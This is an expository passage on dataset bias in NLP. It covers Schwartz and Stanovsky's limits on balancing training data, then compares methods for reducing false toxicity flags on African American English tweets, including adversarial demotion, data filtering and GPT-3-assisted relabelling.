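Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in a dataset, while too much leaves a model nothing to learn. In their example of four training phrases ("very good", "not bad", "very bad" and "not good"), no single word predicts the label, but each pair of words does.

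To balance the pairs as well, a researcher would have to add a negative "very good", a positive "very bad" and so on. Each phrase would then appear equally often with both labels, and a model could learn nothing from the data. Likewise, if the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all the information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough of the useful ones.

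Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that perfectly balanced data would be desirable. When a text doesn't say otherwise, people rely on assumptions that usually hold, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on perfectly balanced data could not learn these assumptions. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think developers have good reason to remove.

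The main reply is that an incomplete repair can still be useful, which Schwartz and Stanovsky accept. They acknowledge that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and help models on new data, and that smaller datasets make training cheaper. For example, when Dixon and colleagues added harmless passages with identity terms to a toxicity dataset, the differences in false positives shrank, although many other correlations remained. The argument is still a reason not to assume that a dataset is free of shortcuts just because its single words are balanced.

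As an alternative, Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest collecting more texts in which negation, sarcasm or metaphor changes a word's usual effect. They would also let models decline to answer. A RoBERTa sentiment classifier labeled "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" positive with 99.99% confidence, although the surprise could have been pleasant or unpleasant.

### Repairing dialect bias

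These methods assume that the labels are mostly right. If annotators have marked harmless tweets in African American English (AAE) as toxic, a model that ignores the dialect will still learn from the wrong labels.

In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect abuse while making it hard for a second model to recognise African American English (AAE) from the classifier's internal representation. On Founta and colleagues' tweets, the false positive rate for offensive language in AAE fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by about one point. On the tweets collected with Hatebase terms, the false positive rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. That second result was calculated from only 49 harmless tweets, because annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the test set as toxic. A dataset with so few harmless AAE tweets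 also gives a classifier little chance to learn that the dialect is harmless.

Zhou and colleagues compared several repairs on Founta and colleagues' tweets, using RoBERTa. One was the version of Clark and colleagues' method that learns how much to rely on a clue, in this case dialect. They also filtered the training data with AFLite and with DataMaps, keeping a third of it each time.

To relabel the tweets, the researchers assumed that a tweet should keep its label when rewritten in another dialect. They used GPT-3 to rewrite toxic-labelled tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier labelled the new version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, about 12%.

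The last two columns of the table come from a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race.

| Method | False positive rate in AAE | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Training with dialect as the clue | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| DataMaps, hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
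| Relabelling | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling gave the lowest false positive rate and narrowed the gap between authors the most, from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. Filtering with DataMaps reduced the false positive rate but hardly changed that gap. The training method had more effect on swear words than on dialect. With swear words as the clue, it reduced the false positive rate for tweets containing them from 64.7% to 43.7%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%.

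Relabelling probably worked better because it corrected some of the annotators' mistakes. Filtering can keep those mistakes, since a wrong label often looks like a hard example. The classifier trained on the relabelled data did slightly worse on the ordinary test set, but that set contains the original annotators' mistakes, so a better classifier could lose points on it.

Zhou and colleagues present the method as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice, because GPT-3 was probably trained on little African American English (AAE) and might add toxic language. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels, they agreed with 84% on average. They recommend that people who speak AAE or have studied it do the labelling, which would also avoid relying on a classifier trained on the faulty labels. Telling annotators about the dialect had already changed their judgments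 in Sap and colleagues' experiment.

New labels cannot correct a skewed selection of tweets, so researchers may also have to collect the harmless AAE tweets that a keyword search missed.
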